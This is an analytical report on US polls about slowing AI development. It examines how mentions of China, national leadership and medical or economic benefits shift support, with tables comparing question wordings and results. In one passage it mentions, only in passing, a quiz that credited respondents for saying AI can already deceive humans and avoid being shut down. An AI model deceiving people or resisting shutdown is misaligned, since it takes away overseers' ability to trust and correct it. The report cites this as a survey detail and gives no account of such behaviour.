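Although 43% of voters called Chinese leadership the greater risk, only 33% then wanted the fastest development, so at least 10% of voters feared China more and still did not want it. America's New Majority Project concludes that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development remains a minority position.

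Support for limits fell by 16 points among Republicans and independents and by 14 points among Democrats. The drop varied much more by age, from 21 points among baby boomers and older voters (73% to 52%) to 2 points among Generation Z, the youngest adults (55% to 53%).

In the Fox News polls, voters under 30 worried less than the oldest voters about the pace of AI, but were more likely to favor careful development when the alternative was a lead over China. Older voters may be more wary of both AI and China, which would explain why the age pattern changes when the question mentions China. The result for voters under 30 is less certain than the others because the poll included only about 300 of them, giving a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

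### What asking twice can get wrong

Sampling error can't explain the drop in support for limits. When the same people answer twice, the margin of error on the change depends on how many switched in each direction. If a is the share who stopped supporting limits, b the share who started supporting them, and n the number of respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n). The slides don't give a and b, only the difference of 0.16. The margin is 1.6 points if nobody moved toward limits, and 2.5 points if 26% moved away and 10% moved toward them. Both are much smaller than the 16-point drop, even after some allowance for weighting.

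Interpreting the change is harder. Repeating the question a few minutes later, after two questions about China, strongly hints to respondents that China should affect their answer, and some will go along with the hint. China was also fresh in their minds, and voters who changed their answer during the survey might have changed back within days. Both effects would make the poll overstate how much China affects opinion outside a survey.

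It may also understate the effect. People don't like to contradict something they said a moment ago, so some who found the argument persuasive may have stuck with their first answer. Others had probably taken competition with China into account in their first answer, so they had no reason to change it when the pollster mentioned China.

It isn't clear which of these errors is larger. The poll also had no comparison group that answered the question twice with unrelated questions in between, so some of the change could come from repetition alone. A split ballot, with 1,000 voters hearing about China before a single question and 1,000 hearing nothing before it, would have avoided most of these problems at no extra cost. The margin of error on the difference would have been about 4.3 points before weighting, which is precise enough to detect a 16-point effect.

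### The reply that voters didn't hear

The New Majority poll gave voters a reason to fear slowing down but left out the obvious reply, that China could slow down too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, the opponent keeps objecting to a pause by the United States alone, while the supporter means one in which both countries slow the training of new AI systems. Voters in the poll immediately faced a question about whether the Chinese Communist Party would keep to such an agreement. That question contains no argument, but it would have made the reply look weaker to voters who had thought of it.

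The reply might win some people back. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives used dials to react to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the US regulated itself, and that most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Focus groups are too small to give percentages for the public, but these men were worried about the US acting alone. A question about slowing AI "in the United States" can't distinguish that worry from opposition to slowing AI at all.

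However, Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people for the nonprofit Fathom, in which support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to cede control. A pollster who mentioned the possibility of an agreement but not this loss of control would bias the question the other way.

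By contrast, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the questionnaire from its survey of 1,202 adults, includes a proposal to require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass tests before general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Sixty percent found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation and could deprive people of many benefits of AI. At the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it, so at least 39% found that objection convincing and still favored the tests.

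None of the ten arguments concerned China, and testing loan software is a much milder measure than slowing AI development. But the survey shows that people can agree with an objection without changing their position. Voters in the New Majority poll saw only the objection, so some may have changed their position because they had no opposing argument to consider. YouGov's 2023 experiment on the six-month pause weakly supports the same conclusion, since adding the critics' reply barely changed support.

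### China as the price of caution

Change Research has twice polled registered voters on stricter AI rules with a competitive drawback stated in the question. In March 2025 it asked 2,299 voters about stricter domestic rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz reports that a majority wanted the rules, including a majority in each party. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 voters about stricter rules even if they meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. A majority again wanted the rules. Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, so support among Republicans may have been below half.

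If Republican support did fall, the mention of China could explain it, but so could the passage of a year. Losing some competitiveness is also less serious than losing the lead. The article calls both overall results majorities but gives no percentages, and a politician worried about China would interpret 51% very differently from 70%.

The word "potentially" makes the trade-off much weaker. A voter who thinks American companies would stay ahead anyway can choose stricter rules without expecting to give anything up. The Logit Group, a market research company, used firmer wording in a poll with Hudson Pacific. Logit reports that 68% of Americans, and 64% of Republicans, favored more regulation "even if it means falling behind China". The write-up gives no dates or sample size, so these figures deserve less weight than the others here.

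The AI Policy Institute's poll from late June 2024 is often cited as evidence that voters care little about an AI race. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible so as to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Few people would object to care or control, and the careful option was also described as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A voter worried about China therefore had a good reason to choose it, so the result doesn't measure how many people would put caution ahead of national security.

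The 1,040 respondents were more closely divided on another question in the same poll. 50% thought the US should use its advantage in AI to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests, while 23% wanted the US to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The cautious option got 25 points less support than the "careful controlled approach" got from either party's voters, although more than a quarter of respondents chose neither option. Neither option involved the US giving up its lead, since the cautious one relied on American power to restrain other countries.

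The wording least favorable to caution comes from a March 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation, or strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". The question named a bad outcome of strict regulation but none of limited regulation, such as an accident or an attack, and "strict" sounds harsher than "careful", the word used in 2024. Even so, 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% said strict regulation and 23% were not sure.

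A question is fairer if both options have a drawback. In spring 2026, a Politico poll asked people to choose between making AI safe and well regulated even if China develops it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China even if that means fewer safeguards. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. These groups are the most likely to hear the argument about China from politicians they trust, and the story doesn't include a figure for all voters. The drawback of choosing safety was also fairly small, because China could develop AI faster for years and still be behind.

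The table shows the results with enough detail to compare. It includes the Fox News question on careful or rapid development.

| Poll | How China or foreign rivals came in | For caution | For speed, or against the measure | Neither | Caution, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first answer | No mention | 66% | 19% | 15% | 78% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second answer | Two questions on China beforehand | 50% | 33% | 17% | 60% |
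| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Building fast would outpace China | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advancement would keep the US ahead | 80% | 19% | Almost none | 81% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Strict rules might let China lead | 43% | 33% | 23% | 57% |
| Politico, spring 2026, MAGA Trump voters only | China might develop faster | 42% | 42% | 16% | 50% |

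Some critics think questions like these force a false choice. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes this objection to a different poll, in which respondents had to choose between help for American workers and incentives for tech companies. It argues that such a question presupposes a conflict, and that pollsters then report the public's choice as a finding. The same objection applies to the questions about China. Someone might believe that safety rules would help American companies by making their products more trusted, but the "even if" questions don't let respondents express that view. Trade-off questions are still useful, since legislators may face the trade-off. But the answers are conditional on it, so they don't show that voters believe safety rules would make the US lose its lead.

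### The size of the shift

No pollster seems to have published an experiment that randomly adds China to a question about pausing or slowing AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the closest one, a 2018 experiment on military competition. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, told all respondents that analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. Three randomly assigned groups also read a short news article, which was different for each group. In one article, a National Security Council official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking appealed to the common good of humanity.

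Participants then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even at the risk of a worse arms race. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead had little effect on the answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

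This is some evidence that a single argument for racing doesn't change many people's views. But the comparison group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment tested arguments about China rather than the effect of mentioning it. Respondents also didn't treat the two policies as opposites. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other.

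Two pairs of questions from recent polls give a rough idea of how mentioning foreign competition affects support for regulation. The Logit Group found that 78% favored more regulation even if it slowed AI development, 10 points more than favored it even if it meant falling behind China. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, one question began with the view that the government should help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", and voters preferred a focus on safety review by 69% to 19%. The next question mentioned red tape and slower innovation instead, and voters preferred safety review by 68% to 20%. The passing reference to foreign rivals therefore made no visible difference. But neither question said that review would cause the country to lose its lead, and having just answered one question may have led voters to answer the other the same way.

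In the same survey, voters considered arguments for and against the US working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI. Supporters argued that AI risks cross borders, and opponents argued that standards could slow American progress while adversaries like China carried on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% not sure. Support was higher, at 65%, for a formal safety review at home, which also came with arguments on both sides. Republicans account for most of the difference. Among them, 49% supported shared standards and 66% supported the review, while support among independents differed by only 5 points. China may not be the whole reason for the gap, since opponents of shared standards also warned of foreign influence over American companies.

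These comparisons suggest that presenting China taking the lead as a real downside of caution reduces support by roughly 10 to 16 points. I have little confidence in either end of that range, because none of the comparisons came from a randomized test and each involved other differences besides the mention of China.

Whether safety rules keep majority support when a question mentions China depends mostly on how much support they had to begin with and how the question describes losing ground to China. Support usually starts at 65% to 80%, so it can generally fall by 10 or 15 points and remain a majority. Safety rules have kept a majority when the question said they would mean "potentially" ceding the lead or falling behind China. When the question said strict rules "might allow" China to lead the world, more respondents chose caution than the alternative, but they were not a majority. In the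 New Majority poll, support for limits ended at 50%, which is too close to call.

A pause has less support to begin with. In YouGov's plainest question, from April 2023, 57% supported a six-month pause and 22% opposed it. If naming China shifted those answers as much as it shifted voters' answers on limits in 2024, the result would be about 41% to 36%. Support for the Sanders–Casar proposal would fall from 68% to about 52%, and opposition would rise from 25% to about 39%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because people who support a pause or a ban may hold their view more firmly than people who support unspecified "limits". They may also care more about China than voters did in 2024. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans call US leadership in AI extremely or very important.

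## Reconciling support for a slowdown with support for national leadership

Most Americans want AI companies to hold back in some way, and most also want their country to lead the world in AI. In spring 2025, the research organization RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of US leadership in developing and using AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated it at least 6 out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. In a Bryson Gillette poll that autumn, 64% of adults said companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should develop it only once someone has confirmed it is safe.

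Polls show support for both a slowdown and national leadership in AI, but they don't establish that many people hold contradictory views. The results seem to conflict because a country that stops work on the most capable AI may lose its lead to one that doesn't. However, some people may care only mildly about leading, and others may not think that leading requires speed.

### How much people care about leading

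Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults seems to show much less enthusiasm than RAND's, with only 43% calling US leadership extremely or very important. The main reason for the difference is probably where each organization drew the line. RAND's 72% includes everyone above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10, whereas Pew's 43% includes only the top two of five answers. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the full split:

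- Extremely important: 22%
- Very important: 21%
- Somewhat important: 34%
- Not too important: 13%
- Not at all important: 9%

Pew's figure rises to 77% if "somewhat important" is included, slightly more than RAND's figure. In RAND's survey, 44% chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43%. The cutoff of 9 is arbitrary, and a cutoff of 8 would give 56%, but a headline could report either survey's result as roughly three-quarters or as less than half.

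(RAND's published table numbers the eleven scores from 1 to 11, although the scale ran from 0 to 10. A reader who takes the row numbers for scores would wrongly conclude that 85% answered 6 or higher.)

The answer labels probably affected the results too. RAND described 10 as "critical to U.S. national interest", which may have made respondents think of security. Pew's respondents chose between verbal labels, and only 22% picked the strongest. AP-NORC used Pew's top two labels in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly less than half of adults in that poll called competing with China an extremely or very important goal for the government's approach to AI. AP-NORC asked about China and government policy, but its result is much closer to Pew's 43% than to RAND's 72%.

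Opinion could also have changed in the 15 months between RAND's survey and Pew's, but each organization published only one reading, so their results don't show a trend. Gallup's published results from its partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project don't show one either. In spring 2025, 79% of adults said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, according to Vigers and Lall, but the main findings Gallup published from the 2026 survey don't include a new figure.

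In both the RAND and Pew surveys, men, older people and people with more education placed more value on national leadership. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say this, by 54% to 34%.

### How many people must hold both views

If 64% of adults want a halt until AI is proven safe and RAND's 72% value US leadership, at least 36% of adults (64 + 72 − 100) must hold both views. The 36% who don't want a halt can make up at most half of the 72% who value US leadership, so the rest of that group must also want a halt. Using Pew's 43% instead of RAND's 72% lowers the minimum overlap to 7%.

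The table applies this formula to several pairs of results. In the first three rows, the two figures come from separate samples.

| Leadership view | View on caution | Same respondents? | Minimum who hold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 6 or higher: 72% | Bryson Gillette, no superhuman AI yet, or ever: 64% | No | 36% |
| Pew, extremely or very important: 43% | Bryson Gillette, as above: 64% | No | 7% |
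| RAND, 10 out of 10: 37% | Bryson Gillette, as above: 64% | No | 1% |
| RAND, 6 or higher: 72% | RAND, oversight of the most capable AI rated 6 or higher: 78% | Yes | 50% |
| Gallup, more advanced AI is important: 79% | Gallup, keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Yes | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute, strategic advantage over developers' freedom: 71% | AI Policy Institute, nothing smarter than humans until companies can show control: 82% | Yes | 53% |

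When applied to separate samples, the formula assumes that both figures describe the same population at the same time. But Bryson Gillette interviewed people about six months after RAND and nearly nine months before Pew. The minimums of 36% and 7% also each have a margin of error of about 4 points, if both samples in each pair had a design effect like AP-NORC's.

The true overlap is probably larger than the minimum. If the two views were unrelated, about 46% of adults would hold both by RAND's measure (0.64 × 0.72) and about 28% by Pew's. But the separate polls don't prove that many people who care intensely about leadership also want a halt. Nearly everyone who gave leadership a 10 may oppose a halt.

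The minimum overlap also differs by party. Bryson Gillette's poll found modest party differences on superhuman AI, so this estimate assumes that 64% of each party wanted to stop or delay it. By Pew's measure, at least 18% of Republicans would then hold both views. Among Democrats the minimum would be zero, because 64% and 34% add up to less than 100%.

Results from a single sample are stronger evidence, although most of them concern milder forms of caution than a halt. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is the closest to the subject of superintelligence. The institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that voters aged 65 and over were the most likely to prioritize strategic advantage (87%) and the most likely to oppose building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it (91%). Those figures imply that at least 78% of them took both positions, so the two views don't simply belong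 to opposing camps.

### Rating goals and choosing between them

One explanation for the overlap is that when a pollster asks about goals one at a time, people can rate two of them highly without having to choose between them. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to growing the economy. About half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competition with China.

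Ratings can still provide some evidence of priorities when people rate every goal on the same scale. About 80% of adults rated human control highly and about 50% rated competition with China highly, so at least about 3 in 10 rated control highly but not competition. Only about 20% didn't rate control highly, so most people who rated competition highly must have rated control highly too.

Gallup's survey is a better test because respondents both rated the importance of an American lead in AI and chose between speed and safety rules. Although 79% said a lead was important, only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible at the expense of safety rules. So at most about one in nine of those who valued a lead chose speed, and at least three-quarters chose the rules.

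This shows that most people who want the US to lead would accept slower development, but not that they would accept second place, because Gallup didn't tell respondents that the rules would make the country lose its lead. Caution has usually remained the more popular choice in questions that name China as the possible winner, but there are exceptions. In an older poll, Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development, even if the latter let countries like China take the lead. They preferred staying at the frontier by 43% to 35%, even though few people would object to the word "responsible".

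A September 2026 Politico poll found a similar tension. In it, 63% of respondents saw "a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*), but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. If people consistently ranked safety above leadership, a group this worried should have accepted a slowdown by a clear margin. Some may have thought that falling behind would leave China to create the same danger.

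Most Americans seem to put safety rules ahead of speed, but there is much weaker evidence that they put safety ahead of national leadership.

### What "leadership" might mean

Neither RAND nor Pew defined leadership in AI, so a respondent might have pictured the country with the most powerful systems or the one with the safest and most trusted AI. Leadership is also relative, so a person could consistently want both a global slowdown and an American lead. If the US and China slowed by the same amount, the country in front would stay in front.

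None of these surveys asked people which meaning they had in mind, but some other answers offer clues. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% of voters put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate. Yet 69% of the same voters wanted the government to focus on safety review instead of helping companies develop AI quickly, so at least 40% gave both answers.

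Those voters may have thought that the US could protect its advantage by holding rivals back instead of developing AI faster. In the same survey, 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI technology with China, Russia and other adversaries. 70% supported requiring companies to protect their systems from foreign governments, though the question mentioned critics' warning that this could slow development.

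The 71% figure has its own weakness. The option combined two goals, so someone who worries about terrorists using AI might have chosen it without caring which country leads. This may explain why Democrats were about as likely as Republicans to choose it (77% and 74%), even though they were 20 points less likely to call leadership highly important in Pew's survey.

Many people also seem to want the US to share its lead with allies. Vigers and Lall report that 42% of adults wanted the US to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and only 14% alone. This fits a slowdown among allies, but it doesn't show support for an agreement with China, which few respondents would have counted as a friendly country.

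*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), written by RAND's survey team for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, looks at cooperation more closely. It reports that 78% of the same 2,000 respondents rated safety monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. The question described this AI as systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability".

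The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and private companies.

The researchers used a multinomial logit model to examine how these choices related to views on leadership. The model estimates how a person's traits and opinions change the odds of choosing each option rather than "none of the above". With the other factors held constant, each extra point respondents gave to the importance of US leadership was associated with about 18% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership and about 26% higher odds of choosing the US government. So people who valued leadership more weren't especially hostile to international management, though they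 leaned slightly more toward their own government.

Respondents also rated how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, and 72% gave at least a 6. This concern followed a different pattern, as each extra point went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government but had no clear association with choosing a multinational partnership. Wanting the US to lead and fearing a Chinese lead are related but separate attitudes, with a correlation of 0.56. RAND also found that people more familiar with AI placed more importance on US leadership but weren't more worried about China leading.

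The paper is good evidence that people can value both American leadership and international cooperation. It is weaker evidence about support for a halt, because the question was worded as if someone would operate increasingly capable AI. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above", the most popular answer, as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. But respondents who wanted nobody to operate such systems had no better option, so some of the strongest supporters of a ban may have chosen it.

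### Believing that China is already ahead

People who don't think the US is ahead in AI might feel it has less to lose from a slowdown. Only 12% of adults in Pew's survey thought the US was more advanced than China in developing AI. 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% considered the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

Gallup found similar doubts in 2025, when 22% said the US was falling behind other countries and 12% said it was moving ahead. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident that the US would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

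However, thinking that China is ahead could also make a person oppose a slowdown, since the US would have more catching up to do. Pew Research Center's breakdowns give a little support to the idea that this belief makes people care less about US leadership. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%) and less likely to call US leadership highly important. The same was true of women compared with men. But these groups differ in many other ways, and Pew's analysis doesn't compare views on leadership between people who think China is ahead and people who don't.

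This explanation has the least evidence behind it. To test it, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents both which country they think is ahead and whether they want a slowdown, then compare the answers.

### Two political readings

RAND asked whether Americans see AI as a "must-win domain of strategic competition" and answered "a resounding yes". It also pointed to broad agreement with the White House, whose AI Action Plan aims for global dominance in the technology. There is a good case for this reading, and a politician who assumed that voters wouldn't mind falling behind would be taking a serious risk. More than a third of RAND's respondents gave leadership the highest possible score, and 38% did the same for concern about China leading. Even in Pew's survey, only 22% called leadership not too important or not at all important.

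But "must-win" is too strong a description of the 72%, since it includes people who rated leadership 6 or 7. RAND also wrote that the public seems to agree that winning the race should be "a top national priority". Its leadership question can't establish that, because respondents didn't compare leadership with any other goal. When AP-NORC let respondents compare goals, competition with China ranked far below human control.

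The opposite reading is that the public wants restraint and has rejected the race for AI leadership. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that polling analyzed by CNN's Harry Enten in September 2026 showed President Trump, who had been arguing that the US must beat China, "deeply out of step with voters" on AI. Labow puts Trump's approval rating on AI that month at 31%, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved.

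These ratings are weak evidence of support for a slowdown, because people can disapprove of a president's handling of AI for many reasons. Some probably disapprove of nearly everything Trump does. Labow also reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so the low rating may partly reflect distrust of politicians. Gallup's results are stronger evidence of support for restraint, because most of the people who wanted an American lead also chose safety rules over speed.

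The two readings conflict only if slowing down would mean losing the lead. Supporters of competition can reasonably cite RAND's 72% figure as an argument against a halt by the US alone, because such a halt would risk the lead that most people say they value. The figure is much less relevant to a halt that also applied to China, and neither RAND nor Pew asked about that kind of halt.

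## Naming economic and medical benefits in the question

Besides threatening a country's lead, slower AI development could delay cures and leave people with lower incomes if AI speeds up medical research and economic growth. Several polls mention benefits like these, and majorities have still chosen caution. But pollsters have mostly described the benefits vaguely, as "innovation" or "breakthroughs", and none seems to have published a question about a pause that would delay a treatment respondents might need.

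### How people rate the benefits and the risks

The most detailed ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, in which Bryson Gillette asked adults to rate possible benefits as reasons to develop advanced AI. The table shows how many called each a very good or somewhat good reason.

| Benefit of expert-level AI | Good reason | Benefit of superhuman AI | Good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
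| Curing diseases | 83% | Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% |
| Education and healthcare regardless of location or income | 75% | Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% |
| Accelerating economic growth | 70% | Competing with other countries | 59% |
| Addressing climate change | 66% | Ending disease, aging and death | 58% |
| Eliminating dangerous jobs | 65% | Enabling space exploration and colonization | 56% |
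| Competing with other countries | 60% | Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% |
| Creating new institutions for cooperation | 57% | | |

The firm may be right to conclude that people are less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI, but the two lists contain different benefits. Only competition with other countries appears in both, and its rating hardly changed (60% and 59%). The drop from 83% for curing diseases to 58% for "ending disease, aging, and death" could mean that people distrust superhuman AI, or just that many don't want to end death.

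Adults also rated risks as reasons not to develop each kind of AI. Between 59% and 64% called each risk of expert-level AI a good reason, and between 61% and 66% said the same of each risk of superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute names "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons, but all six risks of superhuman AI are within 5 points of each other, so the ranking means little.

These risk ratings may be too low because some respondents may have misread the question. Of the respondents, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably think extinction is too unlikely to matter, but the double negative may have led others to answer "bad" because extinction would be bad. Only 16% of adults accepted ordinary or fast development, so at least 7% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI without accepting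 development at either pace.

### Accepting the benefits and still choosing restraint

On average, adults were more likely to accept a benefit of expert-level AI (68%) than a risk (62%), but 57% wanted to stop or delay it. Since 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, at least 40% of adults (83 + 57 − 100) must have agreed with that reason and still wanted to stop or delay it. For superhuman AI, at least 31% must have accepted the scientific benefits and still wanted to stop or delay it.

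This is good evidence that people can find the case for AI attractive without wanting companies to go ahead now, but much weaker evidence that they would give up the benefits. Someone who wants AI developed "only after confirming" its safety can expect the same cures later, and the question didn't say how much later. The people who chose "never" would be giving up the benefits, but they may not have valued them. For expert-level AI, 17% said "never", and 17% did not call curing diseases a good reason to develop it. These could be the same people, so the published figures don't show that anyone who valued the cures was willing to lose them for good.

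The results also don't quite show that most people accepted both lists. A majority accepted each item, but the overlap between the most popular benefit of superhuman AI and its highest-rated risks could be as low as 33%, though it is probably higher.

The breakdown by knowledge of AI suggests that the risks mattered more than the benefits. The table shows the average ratings for superhuman AI among people with high, moderate and low scores on the firm's AI quiz.

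| Quiz score | Average benefit called a good reason | Average risk called a good reason | Never develop it, or only after confirming safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 62% | 75% | 72% |
| Moderate | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| Low | 54% | 50% | 49% |

High scorers were 25 points more likely than low scorers to accept the risks, and their support for restraint was 23 points higher, even though they were also 8 points more likely to accept the benefits.

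This comparison suggests, but doesn't show, that learning about AI makes people more cautious. The quiz gave people credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and avoid being shut down, so people who see AI as dangerous were more likely to get a high score. The groups also differ in age and education.

The poll also can't show how the lists affected people's final positions, because every respondent rated both benefits and risks. To separate the effects of the two lists, the firm would have had to randomly assign people to see only the benefits, only the risks or neither.

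### "Get it right" and other trade-offs

Some pollsters state the downside of caution in the answer options. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of Americans wanted AI companies to go slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted them to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that led to mistakes.

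The question's wording favors the slow option, although each option has an advantage and a drawback. The slow option comes with "get it right the first time", which everyone wants but going slowly doesn't guarantee. The fast option comes with "mistakes", so choosing it means accepting bad work. Neither option fits the view that companies make AI safer by releasing products and fixing the problems they find.

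Axios took the result to mean that the public "would be happy to hit the brakes". Some of the 77% probably chose the slow option because they wanted AI to be made well. In polls from early 2026, only around 6 in 10 people said AI was moving too fast, although those polls came later and most let people say the pace was about right. The age differences may be more informative than the total, since everyone answered the same question. Among baby boomers, 91% chose the slow option, compared with 77% of Generation X, 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

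Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of voters in March 2025 wanted strict government rules to keep AI "safe and fair", even if they slowed innovation. Another 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risks from AI. The remaining 18% chose neither. Both options name a drawback, though "safe and fair" also appeals to people mainly worried about discrimination. The question is about rules, so it doesn't show that 62% would support a pause.

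(In Swartz's later article, the drawback of stricter rules in the same survey is that American companies would become less competitive globally. This may be a looser description of the same question, since the option with fewer rules mentioned competitiveness.)

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, mentioning a drawback of regulation didn't visibly reduce support for it. Voters first chose between required and voluntary government review of advanced models, with no drawback mentioned, and preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Two questions later, the same voters read that too much regulation could "create red tape and slow American innovation", and preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. However, the later question also compared the review to the one for new drugs, which may have made it more attractive.

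The table puts these results beside two earlier ones.

| Poll | Cost of caution that respondents read about | For caution | For speed, or against the measure | Neither | Caution, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023, six-month pause | Threat to research with large social and economic benefits | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% | 18% | 76% |
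| Gallup, spring 2025 | Slower development of AI capabilities | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% | None reported | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, required review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, formal review | Red tape and slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% | 77% |

Among people who took a side, every result except Gallup's is between 75% and 77%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the questions are about different things (a pause, government rules and the behavior of companies). Still, it suggests that the gap between Change Research's 62% and Axios Harris's 77% has more to do with undecided people than with the words "get it right". Mentioning vague drawbacks like slower innovation doesn't seem to change many people's answers.

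In the same June survey, only 17% gave priority to letting developers innovate and "bring benefits of AI to the public" over keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies. This doesn't mean people are indifferent to the benefits, because the question set them against a security concern and tied them to freedom for developers, which is a less popular cause.

### Experiments that add benefits

Comparing different polls can't isolate the effect of naming a benefit. The only published experiment that isolates it for a pause seems to be YouGov's from April 2023. Adding the critics' reply about lost benefits barely changed support, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of several points.

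Larger experiments have measured attitudes to AI in general. In an early one, some people read a single sentence saying that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Support for developing AI was 59% in this group, 58% among people who read no such sentence, and 55% among those who instead read that AI could disrupt lives and end humanity.

A single sentence about AI's benefits may be too little to change anyone's mind. In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, including more accurate diagnosis, personalized treatment and more efficient work. Others read an article of similar length on the risks, and a comparison group read only a short definition of AI. About 3,000 people remained in the analysis, and they answered on scales from 1 to 7.

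The article on benefits raised support for further AI development by 0.24 points, while the article on risks lowered it by 0.67 points. The benefits therefore had about a third as much effect as the risks. (The researchers report exactly the same two numbers for another question, on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The results on caution are more relevant to a slowdown. People who read about the benefits were no less likely to want federal regulation or to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The article on risks increased agreement on both questions, by 0.21 and 0.31 points. So reading about the benefits seems to make people like AI more without making them less cautious.

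There are reasons to doubt this result. The study could have missed a small effect, because the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.15 points on the regulation question. It also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to skip, so the groups may have differed in attentiveness. Most importantly, the article didn't say that regulation or caution would delay the benefits, so a reader could welcome better diagnosis and see no reason to give up safety rules for it.

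A different kind of experiment could measure how people weigh innovation against safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 study, has respondents compare pairs of proposals. The proposals vary in whether they aim at people's safety or at technological innovation, who makes the rules, and whether those rules are national or international. Because these features vary separately, the experiment can measure how much each one affects a proposal's popularity. But every proposal is a form of regulation, and "technological innovation" is as vague as "breakthroughs".

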